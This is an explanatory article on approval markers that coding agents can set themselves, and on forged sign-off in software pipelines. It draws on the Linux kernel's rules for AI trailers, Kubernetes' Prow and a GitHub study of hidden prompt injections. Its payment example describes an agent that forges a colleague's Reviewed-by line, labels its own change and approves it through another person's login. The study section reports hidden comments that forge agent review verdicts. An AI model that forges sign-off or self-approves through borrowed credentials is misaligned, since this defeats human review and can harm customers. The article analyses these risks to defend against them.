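# Approval markers that AI agents can set themselves, and forged sign-off in automated software pipelines

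## What an approval marker is, and when the author can write it

An approval marker is any recorded signal that a person or program treats as permission for a software change to proceed. Common examples are a line in a commit message that names a reviewer, a label on a proposed change, a passing test result, an approving review, and a ticket marked "approved" or "closed". Many teams release software through automated pipelines, in which programs control whether a change moves to the next step. These programs cannot detect whether anyone examined the code, so they check for the marker.

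A coding agent is an AI system that edits code and runs tools and commands to complete a task. It usually holds credentials that let it write to the project, and the same credentials often let it set approval markers, so it can mark its own changes as approved. A programmer with the same access could always do this too.

### From edit to release

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores every saved version of the files. Most use Git, a version control system in which each saved version is called a commit. According to Git's documentation, a commit contains the full set of files, the ID of the commit before it (its parent), the names of an author and a committer, and a message. Git runs these contents through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short and practically unique string, and uses the result as the commit's ID. Because the contents include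 the parent's ID, the new ID covers the history as well as the files. Nobody can alter an existing commit, because changing even one character of the message produces a new commit with a new ID. A branch is a name that points to a commit and moves forward as work continues.

On the hosting platform GitHub, a change usually follows GitHub's recommended path. The developer or agent creates a branch separate from the main one, commits edits there and uploads them. They then open a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review before it enters the main branch. The latest commit of a pull request is its head commit, which changes with each new upload. A test system runs the project's tests on the head commit and reports a status check, a pass or fail result attached to that commit. A reviewer compares the old code with the new and submits one of the three decisions listed in GitHub's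 *Pull request reviews*: comment, approve or request changes. Someone then merges the pull request, which brings its changes into the main branch. Deployment puts the merged code on the machines that customers use.

A gate is a software-enforced rule that determines whether a change may merge or deploy. On GitHub, the usual gate before a merge is branch protection, which blocks changes to a branch unless they meet set conditions, such as one approving review and a passing test.

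### Separation of duties

Review gates rest on separation of duties, the principle that whoever makes a change must not be the only one to approve it. The general principle comes from accounting and computer security. In its glossary entry *SoD*, NIST, the US standards agency, says that no user should have enough privileges to misuse the system alone. It gives the example that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. Under one version, the two-person rule, any authorised user may take the first step and any other authorised user may take the second. Code review has the same structure, with the author taking the first step.

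In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the engineering argument that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it (reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, 2005). The second key adds protection only if the keys are kept apart and different people, programs or organisations are responsible for them.

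SLSA, an industry framework for securing the software supply chain, applies the principle to source code. At the highest level of its *Source* requirements, two trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch, and their agreement must cover the final version submitted. SLSA's definition of a trusted person begins "A human", and automation falls into a separate category called the trusted robot.

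### The decision and the record of it

Approving a change means judging it acceptable, and an approval marker is the system's record that this has happened. Either can exist without the other. If a reviewer reads the code, finds it sound and forgets to press the button, the change stays blocked and the team loses time. A marker set without that judgement lets unexamined code through.

In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared the documentation of four coding agents and GitHub's controls with the legal terms of seven providers. They conclude that an approval on a pull request records that a party with authority performed an action the platform stores as approval, but not what that party understood. The terms often make the user responsible for checking an agent's output, yet they found no documented record, at any step from task assignment to deployment, showing that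 someone had checked it.

This was already true when people did all the reviewing. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that, in one of the web-hosting company's own repositories, people approved over half of the pull requests without comment and "rubber-stamped" 18% within about five minutes. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, particularly of a small change, but the record doesn't show whether it did. There is some evidence that the difference matters. Farrag and Saber cite a study of three open-source projects in which components whose reviews drew little participation had more defects after release, though this is a correlation and the reviewers were human.

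### An example: the retry limit of a payment function

Suppose an online shop has a function that sends a charge to the customer's bank and, if no answer arrives, tries again at most twice. A developer asks a coding agent to reduce the number of failed payments, and the agent raises the limit from two to six. This one-digit edit could charge a customer several times for one order if the bank took the money at the first attempt but its answer was lost. A competent reviewer would ask how the bank handles repeated requests.

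Using the developer's GitHub login, the agent ends its commit message with a commit trailer (a "Key: value" line) that reads "Reviewed-by:" followed by the name of a colleague who has never seen the change. It opens a pull request, adds the label "payments-reviewed", and links the ticket that requested the work, using a closing keyword in the description. The tests pass, though none simulates a lost answer. A second agent session (one run of an agent, with its own instructions and transcript) uses the team lead's login to submit an approving review. The change merges, and the keyword makes GitHub close the ticket automatically.

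| Marker | Who made it | Program that reads it | What it is attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed-by trailer | The agent, in its own commit message | A release script that rejects commits without a reviewer's name | One commit |
| "payments-reviewed" label | The agent, through the developer's login | A merge script that picks up pull requests with this label | The pull request, whatever its head commit |
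| Green status check | The test system | Branch protection | The commit that the tests ran on |
| Approving review | A second agent session, through the team lead's login | Branch protection | The pull request, with the ID of the commit reviewed |
| Closed ticket | GitHub, at the merge, because of a keyword the agent wrote | A deployment script that releases only finished tickets | The ticket |

The history shows five markers and the names of three people. The developer asked for the work but may not have looked at the result, and the colleague did nothing. The team lead's involvement depends on the second session's instructions, which the platform has no record of. Only the test result came from a process that neither agent session ran, and the tests did not cover the danger.

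### Four questions to ask of any marker

The same questions apply to each marker in the table, and to any other that a pipeline might use:

1. Can the author write it with the credentials it holds?
2. Does it name the exact version that someone approved?
3. Who relies on it?
4. What does it leave unshown?

Whether an author can set an approval marker depends on permissions, not on who normally sets it. In the example, the test system reported the green check, but according to GitHub's *Status checks*, anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any status check in it. By default, then, an agent with write access could have reported the pass itself. The review is harder for an author to supply because it must come from a different account. In the example, this requirement failed to prevent self-approval because a second session had a second login. A useful inventory of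 credentials therefore includes all those that the agents working on a change can reach, even those held by sessions that did not write it.

Approval markers differ in how reliably they identify the version that was approved. A label stays on a pull request when a new head commit arrives, so it can remain after the code it was applied to has changed. A trailer is part of the commit message, which Git includes in the commit's hash, so adding a reviewer's name to an existing commit creates a new one. If the trailer is added after the review, it is therefore in a different commit from the one the reviewer examined. The files in the two commits may be identical, but someone has to compare them to know.

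How much a false marker matters depends on who or what relies on it. A label that only reminds colleagues of something in one project may start a deployment in another. Trouble can arise when a team gives an existing label a new use. For example, a team that let everyone edit labels when they only sorted the work may later attach a release script to one without changing the permissions. Auditors and customers also rely on markers, often long after the merge and without access to the people involved.

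An approval marker usually doesn't show what its reader most wants to know. A passing test shows nothing about cases it doesn't cover. GitHub also reports a skipped job as a success, so even a required green check doesn't necessarily mean that the test ran. An approving review identifies an account, not a person. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a "principal" as the entity that receives authorisations, and calls it "the unit of accountability in a computer system". If a developer and three agent sessions share a login, the platform treats all four as one accountable principal.

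### Open self-certification, delegated approval and forgery

Self-certification is an approval written by the same party whose work it approves. A team may openly permit it, or let an agent other than the author approve. SLSA allows an organisation to give a trusted robot a standing exception to two-party review, for example for automatic dependency updates. Since September 2026, GitHub administrators can let the Copilot review agent submit approvals that count toward the required number. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes the setting as off by default, and new commits cancel the agent's approval as they would a person's. Such an approval is self-certification only if the same agent also wrote the change. Anthropic's review agent comments on nearly every pull request in the company but does not approve any, and the company's *Bringing Code Review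 to Claude Code* describes approval as "still a human call". An open policy of agent approval may be unwise, but it does not deceive anyone who knows the policy and can see which account approved.

Delegated approval, in which a person lets an agent submit reviews through that person's own account, is less visible. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a startup where some of these approvals conveyed the technical lead's decision, others rested on an agent's assessment, and nobody recorded which were which. Such an approval is not a forgery, because the account holder consented to the arrangement, but it can still mislead an auditor who takes the account name as proof that a person read the code.

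Forged sign-off is a marker that attributes a review or approval to someone who did not give it, like the trailer in the payment example. Only this kind of marker is forgery in the strict sense. It does not require an intention to deceive, because an agent that copies the format of earlier commit messages, including the names, produces the same false attribution as one trying to get around a rule.

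The record alone may not show which case applies. GitHub would store the same team lead's review of the retry limit whether the approval was delegated or forged. It was delegated if the lead had told the second session to approve any pull request whose tests passed. It was forged if the session found the lead's login on a shared machine and used it without the lead's knowledge.

### Why coding agents make an old weakness matter more

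Manji writes that "Agents did not create new kinds of control failure", and the history of shared passwords and unread approvals supports this. But the weakness now comes into play more often. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that between 22% and 29% of more than 120,000 repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026. In the projects followed by *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), the share of commits attributed to AI, excluding conventional bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Some companies rely on agents much more. Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, according to Clinton in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, and Anthropic reports that its merges per day have grown more than tenfold.

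An agent also needs write access to be useful, and a written instruction does not narrow that access. Teams often put rules for agents in a file called AGENTS.md, but *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out that a sentence in that file records what the team intends without enforcing it. People who supervise agents may not notice when an agent departs from that intent. The survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily look as closely at the actions it asks to perform. In 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action it tested, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, though the correlations were weak to moderate. Adding a label or submitting a review is such an action, and it does not appear in the code the developer inspects.

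The shared login is the easiest part of the problem to avoid. Running an agent through a developer's existing account probably appeals largely because it needs no setup. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the practice as a control gap that existing identity standards can close, and advises against running an agent under shared credentials or those of the person it acts for.

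## Sign-off and review lines in commit messages

A commit trailer, such as the "Reviewed-by" line in the payment example, is as easy to write as any approval marker. Whoever creates a commit also writes its message, and Git stores that message without checking whether the people it names exist, have seen the change or agreed to be named. Even someone without write access to the project can type the line into a commit on their own computer and then submit the commit for merging.

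Much of the practice comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Its developers have documented what each trailer means and who may give it, and in 2025 and 2026 they argued in public about which ones an AI system may add.

### What the lines certify

Kernel contributors normally email patches, which are changes in text form, to public mailing lists instead of opening pull requests. A maintainer, the developer responsible for the part of the kernel being changed, applies the patches that are ready. Trailers, which kernel developers usually call tags, record who did what.

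Signed-off-by is a legal statement about where code came from. Under the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), the person who adds it essentially certifies that they wrote the code or received it from someone entitled to pass it on, and that they have the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence. Each person who handles the patch adds a line, so the lines form a chain from the author to the maintainer. The certificate does not cover quality, so a developer can truthfully sign off code that does not work.

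The Reviewed-by tag does concern the quality of a change. It is defined as "a statement of opinion" that the change is appropriate and has no serious technical issues left. The kernel developer Krzysztof Kozlowski quoted this definition in a patch he proposed to the kernel's guide for contributors in May 2026. The tag credits the reviewer and shows the maintainer how much review the change has had.

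| Trailer | What it states | Who may give it under the kernel's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | The signer has the right to submit the code under its licence | People only |
| Reviewed-by | The reviewer has examined the patch and sees no serious remaining problem | "A person with known identity", in those words since May 2026 |
| Acked-by | The person accepts the change, often without a full review | Usually a maintainer of the affected code |
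| Assisted-by | An AI tool helped to make the patch | The contributor, who had to include it from Linux 7.0 until autumn 2026 |

The change history of the Linux kernel documentation (2026) contains a typical set of sign-off and review lines. In July 2026 the developer Lorenzo Stoakes submitted a patch that linked two pages about AI tools. The commit has his Signed-off-by, two Acked-by lines and three Reviewed-by lines, followed by the Signed-off-by of Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation and applied the patch. The last line is a Message-ID, the unique identifier of the email in which the patch arrived.

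### The mailing-list archive as proof of review

The contributors' guide tells authors to copy the Reviewed-by and Tested-by tags they receive on the mailing list into their patches before sending the next version, so in ordinary kernel work the author of a change types its reviewers' names. Each reviewer has already sent the tag in a public email, so this is not self-certification. But the commit contains only the author's copy, and an invented tag would look the same. To check a tag, a reader has to find the reviewer's email in the list's archive, which the Message-ID makes fairly easy.

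Software does much of the copying, and the best-known tool is b4, maintained by Konstantin Ryabitsev. Given a patch's Message-ID, b4 downloads the discussion from the archive and adds any trailers it finds in the replies to the patch. Authors use it to update their patches between versions, and maintainers use it to pick up tags that came in late. By default, b4 compares the email address in a tag with the address that sent the reply, and omits the tag if they differ. This stops one person from offering a tag in another's name. The check does not cover tags that the author has already typed into the patch, and a matching address identifies only the mail account, so it does not prove who wrote the reply.

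Copying a tag can also attach it to code the reviewer hasn't read. The reviewer reads one version of a patch, and the author adds the tag to the next, which may contain other changes. Authors are supposed to remove a tag if the patch has changed substantially since the review, but they decide what counts as substantial.

Few company pipelines have a public archive to check their trailers against. In the payment example, the release script had no email to compare the colleague's name with. Other programs also read trailers. For example, OpenSSF Scorecard, which rates the security practices of open-source projects, accepts certain trailers as signs of review.

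### The kernel's rules for AI agents

The kernel community began to discuss AI tools and trailers in earnest in July 2025. Gilbert (2025) proposed a tag to disclose automatically generated code. Ryabitsev doubted the need, since the community had long accepted auto-formatted code and generated unit tests without labelling them.

Three days later Sasha Levin, another kernel developer, posted draft rules specifically for coding agents, which Cook (2025) quotes in a reply. An agent must not add a Signed-off-by tag "pointing to themselves", and it must identify itself in a Co-developed-by tag with its name, model and version. Cook accepted both rules but noticed a conflict with checkpatch.pl, the script that kernel developers use to find formatting mistakes in patches. The script checked for a sign-off from each co-developer, which the draft rules forbade an agent to give.

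Senior Linux kernel developers discussed the question at the 2025 Maintainers Summit. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed on human accountability for every patch and disclosure of tool use, and did not welcome purely machine-generated submissions. Levin promised to document this without committing to enforce it, and posted the text in December. Corbet said he would apply it "if nobody screams", then reported in the patch's thread that nobody had. The document shipped with Linux 7.0 in 2026.

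The July draft banned agents only from signing off in their own name. Under the final text, *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation, agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", so an agent that signs with its user's name also breaks the rule. The human submitter adds their own tag and must review all the AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it.

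A new tag, Assisted-by, replaced Co-developed-by for disclosing AI assistance. It gave the agent's name and model version, as in "Claude:claude-3-opus", followed by any specialised analysis tools. Levin's patch also added a notice to AI assistants in the kernel's README file that they must read the document before contributing.

A companion page in the Linux kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, appeared at about the same time. Under these guidelines, contributors should be open about their tools in the description of a change and in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. They should also understand what they submit well enough to defend it. If they cannot, a maintainer may reject the patches without a detailed review.

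### How the Assisted-by tag lost the model name and then disappeared

In March 2026, Van Assche (2026) reported that checkpatch.pl flagged the new tag even when contributors used it as required. The main guide for contributors did not mention the requirement until Corbet added a short note in the hope that "a few more contributors will see it".

By summer the objections had turned to the model names. On 1 July Christian Brauner complained that the project's history had started to work like a free advertising platform for AI companies (quoted in Hildenbrand, 2026). Corbet (2026) remembered two reasons for recording the names. Developers could find the commits a particular model might have tainted if a copyright ruling went against it, and could find its commits if it proved prone to certain security flaws. He did not know whether either would ever be useful.

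The next day, Jeff Layton proposed abolishing the requirement. In an exchange quoted in Stoakes (2026), he argued that not everyone followed it and that its purpose was unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, wanted to keep it because he reviewed a patch differently when he knew that a language model had helped. He did not mind which name contributors put in the tag, and if they lied about using a model, "that's on them". Stoakes, too, preferred incomplete information to none. Vlastimil Babka saw no way to enforce the requirement, because contributors who left out the tag could deny having used a model (quoted in a separate message, Stoakes 2026).

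The dispute over names ended in a compromise. On 22 July, Corbet (2026) reposted a patch by Brauner that shortened the disclosure to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model, with the analysis tools still optional. Corbet was nervous about setting policy without consensus, and said at least one maintainer was stripping the tags from patches before applying them. Those who replied supported the change, and by September the shorter form was in the Linux kernel documentation.

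In October Levin, who had written the original rule, proposed removing the tag. According to his figures, reported in Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of the 18,533 non-merge commits in the upcoming Linux 7.3 had the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much more widespread. Many contributors did not know about the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, rejected the idea of restricting particular tools and wanted developers to understand what they submit, whatever they used to write it.

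Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, described the decision as made in mid-October, before the patch had merged. By early November the Linux kernel documentation no longer mentioned Assisted-by. The ban on Signed-off-by remained, as did a rule that an assistant looking for bugs must never send anything itself.

The low coverage undermined the two reasons that Corbet had recalled. A search for the commits that one model had influenced would miss most of them if most had no tag. Gaps mattered less for Kroah-Hartman's use, since he could still learn something about a patch from its tag when it had one. But anyone who took a missing tag as a sign that a person had written the code could be wrong.

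Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. According to a report quoted in *Corporate Linux* (2026), on the personal blog LPAR, they suggested putting this information in the cover letter. *Corporate Linux* objects that it will be hard to tell later whether a defect came from AI-generated code. The objection has some force, because a cover letter does not normally become part of the commit. Readers of the code will have to look for the information in the mailing-list archive, where it will appear only if the contributor supplied it.

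### The dispute over Sashiko's review tags

In May 2026, while the disclosure rule was still in force, a separate argument began over reviews. Sashiko, a bot that reviews kernel patches with language models and emails its comments to developers, had begun to send Reviewed-by tags for patches in which it found no problems. Roman Gushchin, who ran the bot, wanted maintainers to know when it had finished without having to check its website.

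In *Stop false review statements*, Kozlowski (2026) told the bot on the morning of 16 May to "stop faking tags". He objected that a program had made a statement reserved for people, not that it had used somebody else's name. He based his objection on the wording of the guide. The reviewer's statement begins with "I", and he argued that a tool cannot speak in the first person. He also argued that the tag states an opinion, which a tool cannot hold, and that when the guide lets "any interested reviewer" offer the tag, "reviewer" has its ordinary English meaning of a person. He thought the bot's comments were poor as well, and said he would reject every tag from such tools.

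Guenter Roeck, also a maintainer, asked where the rules forbade it. The policy on AI covered contributions, and he could find nothing in it about reviews. He had seen Sashiko find many real bugs, some in patches that already had Reviewed-by tags he presumed were from people. After several weeks of its reviews, he trusted its feedback "significantly more than human reviews". In the parts of the kernel he maintained, he would ignore Kozlowski's rejections until there was an official policy.

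They also disagreed about how often the bot was right. Kozlowski estimated that roughly 80 to 90% of its reports were false positives. Roeck replied that 80 to 90% of the reports he had seen were correct. Both figures are impressions, since neither man presented a count. They may also have been looking at different kinds of code, and Kozlowski had stopped reading the bot's emails. A third maintainer, Mauro Carvalho Chehab, had received one set of comments, nine replies on a series of 13 patches, which included both real problems and false ones.

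Sashiko sent a Reviewed-by tag when it had found nothing wrong, so how far to trust the tag depends on how often the bot missed a real bug in a patch it passed. Even an exact false-positive rate would be weak evidence of this, because a reviewer that raises too many alarms could still be reliable when it raises none. The false positives do explain why some maintainers found the bot tiresome.

Ryabitsev (2026) objected that Reviewed-by is a "person-trailer" and that adding oneself to a commit in this way is "a *binding responsibility* for the change". Many kernel tools also copy the people named in these tags into later emails about the same code, such as bug reports. If the address belongs to a bot, no developer receives the message.

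Laurent Pinchart, another developer in the thread, compared the bot with inexperienced human reviewers. Maintainers already decide how much weight to give each person's tags, and may give a beginner's tags little. But beginners learn from corrections, and the kernel needs more skilled reviewers. Sashiko produced reviews on a much larger scale and would not learn from the exchange, even if its makers improved it later. Pinchart thought a Reviewed-by tag from a language model was misleading, but he was content for individual maintainers to use its comments.

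Corbet (2026), who wrote the disputed text, said that he and those who agreed to it had been thinking of humans. He could not claim that the text settled the matter, because automated reviewers "weren't really on the radar at that time". He suggested "Scanned-by" as an alternative. Arnaldo Carvalho de Melo, who contributes to Sashiko, proposed a tag for AI analysis that each maintainer could choose to receive.

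Jani Nikula explained that in parts of the kernel's graphics code, at least two people must be involved before a developer adds a change. A Reviewed-by tag is one way to record this. If developers there had treated a bot's tag like a person's, a change involving only one person could have appeared to meet the requirement. Nikula expected the two-person rule to stay, regardless of any new tags for AI review.

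Gushchin conceded within eight hours of Kozlowski's first message. He pointed out that tools had been appearing in Reported-by tags for years. Kroah-Hartman answered that crediting a tool with finding a problem is different from declaring that there is none. Gushchin paused the Reviewed-by tags until the developers could agree. Kroah-Hartman asked him to announce a clean result in different wording "that our tools will not pick up", and he accepted.

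On 20 May Kozlowski posted the second version of a patch to make the rule explicit. Under the patch, only a reviewer who has done the work "and is a person with known identity" may offer the tag. Kroah-Hartman and several other developers endorsed it, and Corbet (2026) applied it on 25 May.

The patch itself shows that reviewers may not have approved the exact text their tags appear on. David Hildenbrand had suggested adding "with known identity", and Kozlowski added the words in the second version. He kept the tags he had received for the first version, assuming the addition was in the same spirit. He disclosed this in the part of the email that Git leaves out when a maintainer applies a patch. The change was small and nobody seems to have objected, but someone reading only the commit would take the tags as approval of the final wording.

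Kernel developers still use AI to review patches. Posch reports that in August Jakub Kicinski announced a budget for reviewing patches with Meta's language models, and that the developers run several models on each patch to filter out invented findings.

### What a written rule does without a check

The rule on reviewers addressed a bot that used its own name and had an operator who read his email. Gushchin stopped the tags before the rule existed, so the episode doesn't show how well the rule would restrain someone less cooperative. In May, Roeck could reasonably say that the guide did not forbid a bot's tag, but the rule now clearly forbids it. A drawback is that a tag in the bot's name would have recorded in the history that a program had examined the patch, while the plain sentence that replaced it probably stays only in the archive.

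The problem is harder to detect when a developer asks an agent to review a patch and then sends a Reviewed-by tag in their own name without reading the code. The tag names a person with a known identity, and the archive contains the developer's own email giving the tag. This violates only the condition that the reviewer "has done the work", and neither the commit nor the archive shows whether that condition was met.

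The Assisted-by trailer is the best available evidence of how well a trailer rule works when compliance is voluntary, and a 10% share of commits is not encouraging. However, that figure measures compliance with a duty to add a trailer, which an agent must be told about or find for itself, whereas the ban on Signed-off-by requires an agent to leave one out. Levin's README notice may reach agents that read the project's files before they start, but it provides no more enforcement than an AGENTS.md file does.

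You can't tell from commits whether AI agents are obeying the Linux kernel's ban on adding Signed-off-by lines. Git has an option that adds the line with whatever name and address the user has configured. If an agent uses it on a developer's computer, the line is identical to one the developer would add. Some projects outside the kernel run a program that rejects commits without a sign-off matching the author, but it would accept the line whether the agent or the developer added it.

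Yet the ban survived in November, while the disclosure tag, Assisted-by, did not. One likely reason is that the ban is useful even when violations go undetected. A developer who sends a patch with their own name under the certificate has accepted responsibility for it, even if an agent typed the line, and maintainers know whom to hold accountable if the code turns out to belong to someone else. Assisted-by was meant to provide information, so it became less useful each time a contributor left it out.

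This reasoning does not apply to a Reviewed-by tag that names a third party. The colleague in the payment example accepted nothing and may never learn that the line exists. On a kernel mailing list, the colleague might notice, because patches are public and the tools copy named reviewers into later discussion. That is much less likely in a private repository where a script only searches for a name.

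A project with a mailing list archive could have a program look up each Reviewed-by tag before a merge, confirm that the named reviewer sent it, and compare the version they reviewed with the version being merged. b4 already does part of this when it collects tags. This check would catch an agent that invents a reviewer. No new kind of trailer could do that, because the commit's author can type or omit any trailer, and this would have included the Acted-By line, which its proposer has since withdrawn.

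## Labels and comment markers that release the next step

A label is a short tag, such as "bug", that people attach to a pull request or an issue (a reported problem or task). Unlike a trailer, it is not part of any commit, so people can add or remove it without changing the code's history. Most labels only sort work, but a label becomes a gate when a team sets up a program that runs tests, merges the change or deploys it when it detects that label.

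### How a label becomes a gate

When someone adds a label, GitHub records which account added it and can notify other programs. Some programs act on the notification if the label's name matches the one in their settings. Others, like the merge script in the payment example, periodically search for every pull request with the label and take whatever head commit they find.

Teams require a label before testing because tests run the submitted code, sometimes on a machine that holds passwords or can write to the repository. In an example of safe handling from OpenSSF, the foundation that publishes Scorecard, the test system fetches untrusted code only for pull requests with a certain label. In Kubernetes, an open-source project for running applications across many machines, tests on an unknown contributor's pull request wait until a project member comments "/ok-to-test". Later uploads start new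 tests automatically, so that comment can also release code written after it was posted.

GitHub has long let users apply labels only if they have the triage role or a higher one (write, maintain or admin). The triage role is for people who organise issues and pull requests, and it does not let them change code. If a label starts a deployment, someone who cannot change the code may therefore be able to release it.

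### Kubernetes' Prow, step by step

Kubernetes puts a program between the person and the label. Prow, the project's automation system, reads commands that people type as comments on a pull request. It checks who typed them and sets the labels itself. According to Prow's *Plugins*, each self-contained part of the code has a file named OWNERS, which lists the reviewers and approvers for that directory. A change passes through these steps:

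1. Prow suggests reviewers and posts a comment that lists the OWNERS files whose approvers still have to agree.
2. A reviewer who is satisfied comments "/lgtm", short for "looks good to me", and Prow adds the "lgtm" label. Any collaborator on the repository may give this command, whether or not Prow suggested them, but the author of the change may not.
3. Approvers comment "/approve". Each approval covers the approver's directory and everything below it. Once every changed file has an approval, Prow adds the "approved" label. A single approver for the top directory can clear the whole change.
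4. Tide, the program that merges, looks for pull requests that have both labels. It merges one when its turn comes and its tests have passed.

When a new commit is added, Prow removes "lgtm" and a reviewer has to give it again. Prow bases "approved" on the approvers' latest comments, which remain after a new commit, so that label should stay if the commit changes only files that the same approvers cover. If the agent in the payment example had raised the retry limit after the pull request had both labels, the pull request would have lost "lgtm" and probably kept "approved". Any collaborator except the author could then have restored "lgtm".

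Prow bars authors from giving "/lgtm" to their own changes, but not "/approve". In Prow's worked example, the bot's first comment already lists the author as having approved the change. Crickenberger (2018), in *Allow /lgtm to not also mean /approve*, proposed that Kubernetes stop counting authors' approval automatically but still let them give it explicitly. Because an author who is also an approver can supply "/approve", separation of duties depends on "/lgtm", which more people are allowed to give.

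The names in the bot's comment can also mislead. In the worked example, one person types "/approve" but is an approver only for an unrelated directory, so the command clears none of the changed files. The final notice still lists that person among four people who approved, although only two of them had cleared the files.

A single decision can also produce both labels. Istio's *Head up* describes the networking project's Prow setup, where an approving GitHub review counts as both commands.

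Some labels block a change until they are removed. Under Kubernetes' *Pull Request Process*, Tide ignores a pull request while it has a "hold" or "work in progress" label. The rules for the project's documentation let anyone place a hold with a comment, and Kubernetes lets anyone cancel one the same way. This is convenient for contributors who want to pause their own changes, but it gives little protection to a colleague who places a hold after finding a problem, because the author, or an agent working for the author, can lift it.

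Kubernetes (2022) says that "/lgtm" makes it clear from the comments "that a review was made". The command shows only that an account other than the author's typed it, which is still more than an ordinary label shows.

### The same label set by hand

Prow's check covers its own commands, but people can also set the same label from GitHub's label menu. This came up in January 2017, when the Kubernetes developer Brendan Burns rebased a pull request (moved its changes onto a newer version of the main branch). Rebasing creates new commits, so the pull request lost the "lgtm" label that a reviewer had given it. The bot rejected Burns's command to restore the label. Burns (2017), in *self-lgtm + rebase*, then asked about setting it by hand: "does the bot rip that off too?"

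Tide checks for the labels, so a rule in the command keeps authors from approving their own work only if they cannot set the label directly, or if some program checks who set it. Several developers in the thread saw little danger. Clayton Coleman said they were "on the honor system" and had seen very little abuse of it. These developers were tired of asking reviewers to approve the same code again after a rebase, and most of those who commented preferred to exempt trusted authors.

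That was a reasonable position for maintainers who knew each other and would have to answer for a bad merge. An agent that uses a maintainer's login can change labels just as the maintainer can, though nobody in the project decided to trust it. It can also label every pull request it opens, so a low rate of past abuse is a poor guide to the risk.

A merge script can close this gap if it checks on GitHub which account applied the label and accepts the label only from the checking program's account. It should also compare the head commit with the version that the reviewer saw. Michael Taufen made a similar suggestion in the 2017 thread, that after a merge the bot send the reviewer the differences between the version they had passed and the version that went in. The reviewer would then learn about a bad change, though this would not stop it from being merged.

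### Hidden markers that agents leave for each other

Agents also coordinate through HTML comments, which GitHub keeps in the raw text of an issue or pull request but does not show on the web page. An agent that reads the raw text receives them. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, measured how often people and programs use such text to address AI systems.

The researchers collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million items. They added roughly 48 million from GH Archive, a partial public record that also includes comments and reviews. Their GH Archive sample goes back to August 2025. After removing routine bot output, they found hidden text in about 4.9 million items, which two language models narrowed to 13,141. In 60% of those, the only hidden text was what GitHub had copied from the projects'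 own templates. The researchers examined the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281 cases in 435 repositories.

| Use of the hidden text | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A project coordinates its own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims a task so that others skip it |
| Someone steers what an AI system writes | 374 | A request for reviews in Japanese |
| A project restricts or identifies outside agents | 345 | An instruction not to edit the section reserved for people |
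| Someone attacks another party's agent | 43 | A false note that an issue has already passed review |

In the aidevops project, an agent claims work by posting a hidden comment with its name, the time and a random number. It then waits eight seconds and rereads the discussion, and the earliest claim wins. A false claim could stop other agents from doing the work, but it would not let any code through.

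Forty-seven markers in 10 projects are more relevant here because they record an approval, readiness to merge or a bypassed check, with wording such as "VERDICT: APPROVE" or "gate-bypassed". Twenty-eight of them belong to one family, all in the format of a single tool or project. One review marker described in the study contains a commit hash along with the verdict "auto-merge", so the program that reads it can at least compare the approved version with the current one.

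Forty-seven is probably too low a count of the gates that depend on such text. Nakibly and Babo were studying text aimed at AI, so they left out 213 markers that only automated test and build checks read and 313 that only conventional bots read, some of which may well release a next step. Their sample of comments is also incomplete, because by August 2026 GH Archive held only about 2% of the issue volume that their own collection recorded. However, the projects that coordinate agents this way are mostly small and new, and their median repository has one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. The practice is spreading quickly, from 11 projects in June to 69 in September among new issues and pull requests.

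Anyone who can comment can type a marker in the same format. A forged marker works only if the program that reads it doesn't check who wrote it, and the researchers did not inspect the programs for this check. They found no attack that copied a project's actual marker, but eight of the 43 attacks tried to forge an agent's verdict. In one, an outsider added a hidden note to an issue in Microsoft's agent-framework repository, claiming that the issue had already passed review and telling the sorting agent to report a pass. When the researchers replayed the attacks on five models with simulated tools, the smallest model followed four of the eight forgeries and the other four models followed none.

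They advise verifying the author of a marker before acting on it, and accepting markers only from the project's own bots and trusted accounts. For anything that grants permission, they prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label or a check status. These checks would stop the outsider in the Microsoft example. They would do much less to prevent self-certification, because insiders or the projects' own bots wrote about 97% of the coordination markers, and an agent marking its own change would normally be on the list of trusted accounts. The program therefore also has to compare the author of the marker with the author of the change, and reject the marker if they are the same. GitHub also doesn't reserve labels for maintainers, since anyone with the triage role can apply one.

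### "Review passed" files in the working directory

Agents can also pass approvals to each other in files. Suppose the payment team has one agent session write the change and a second review it. The reviewing session saves a file containing "review passed" in the working directory, the folder that holds the code being changed. A deployment script continues if it finds the file.

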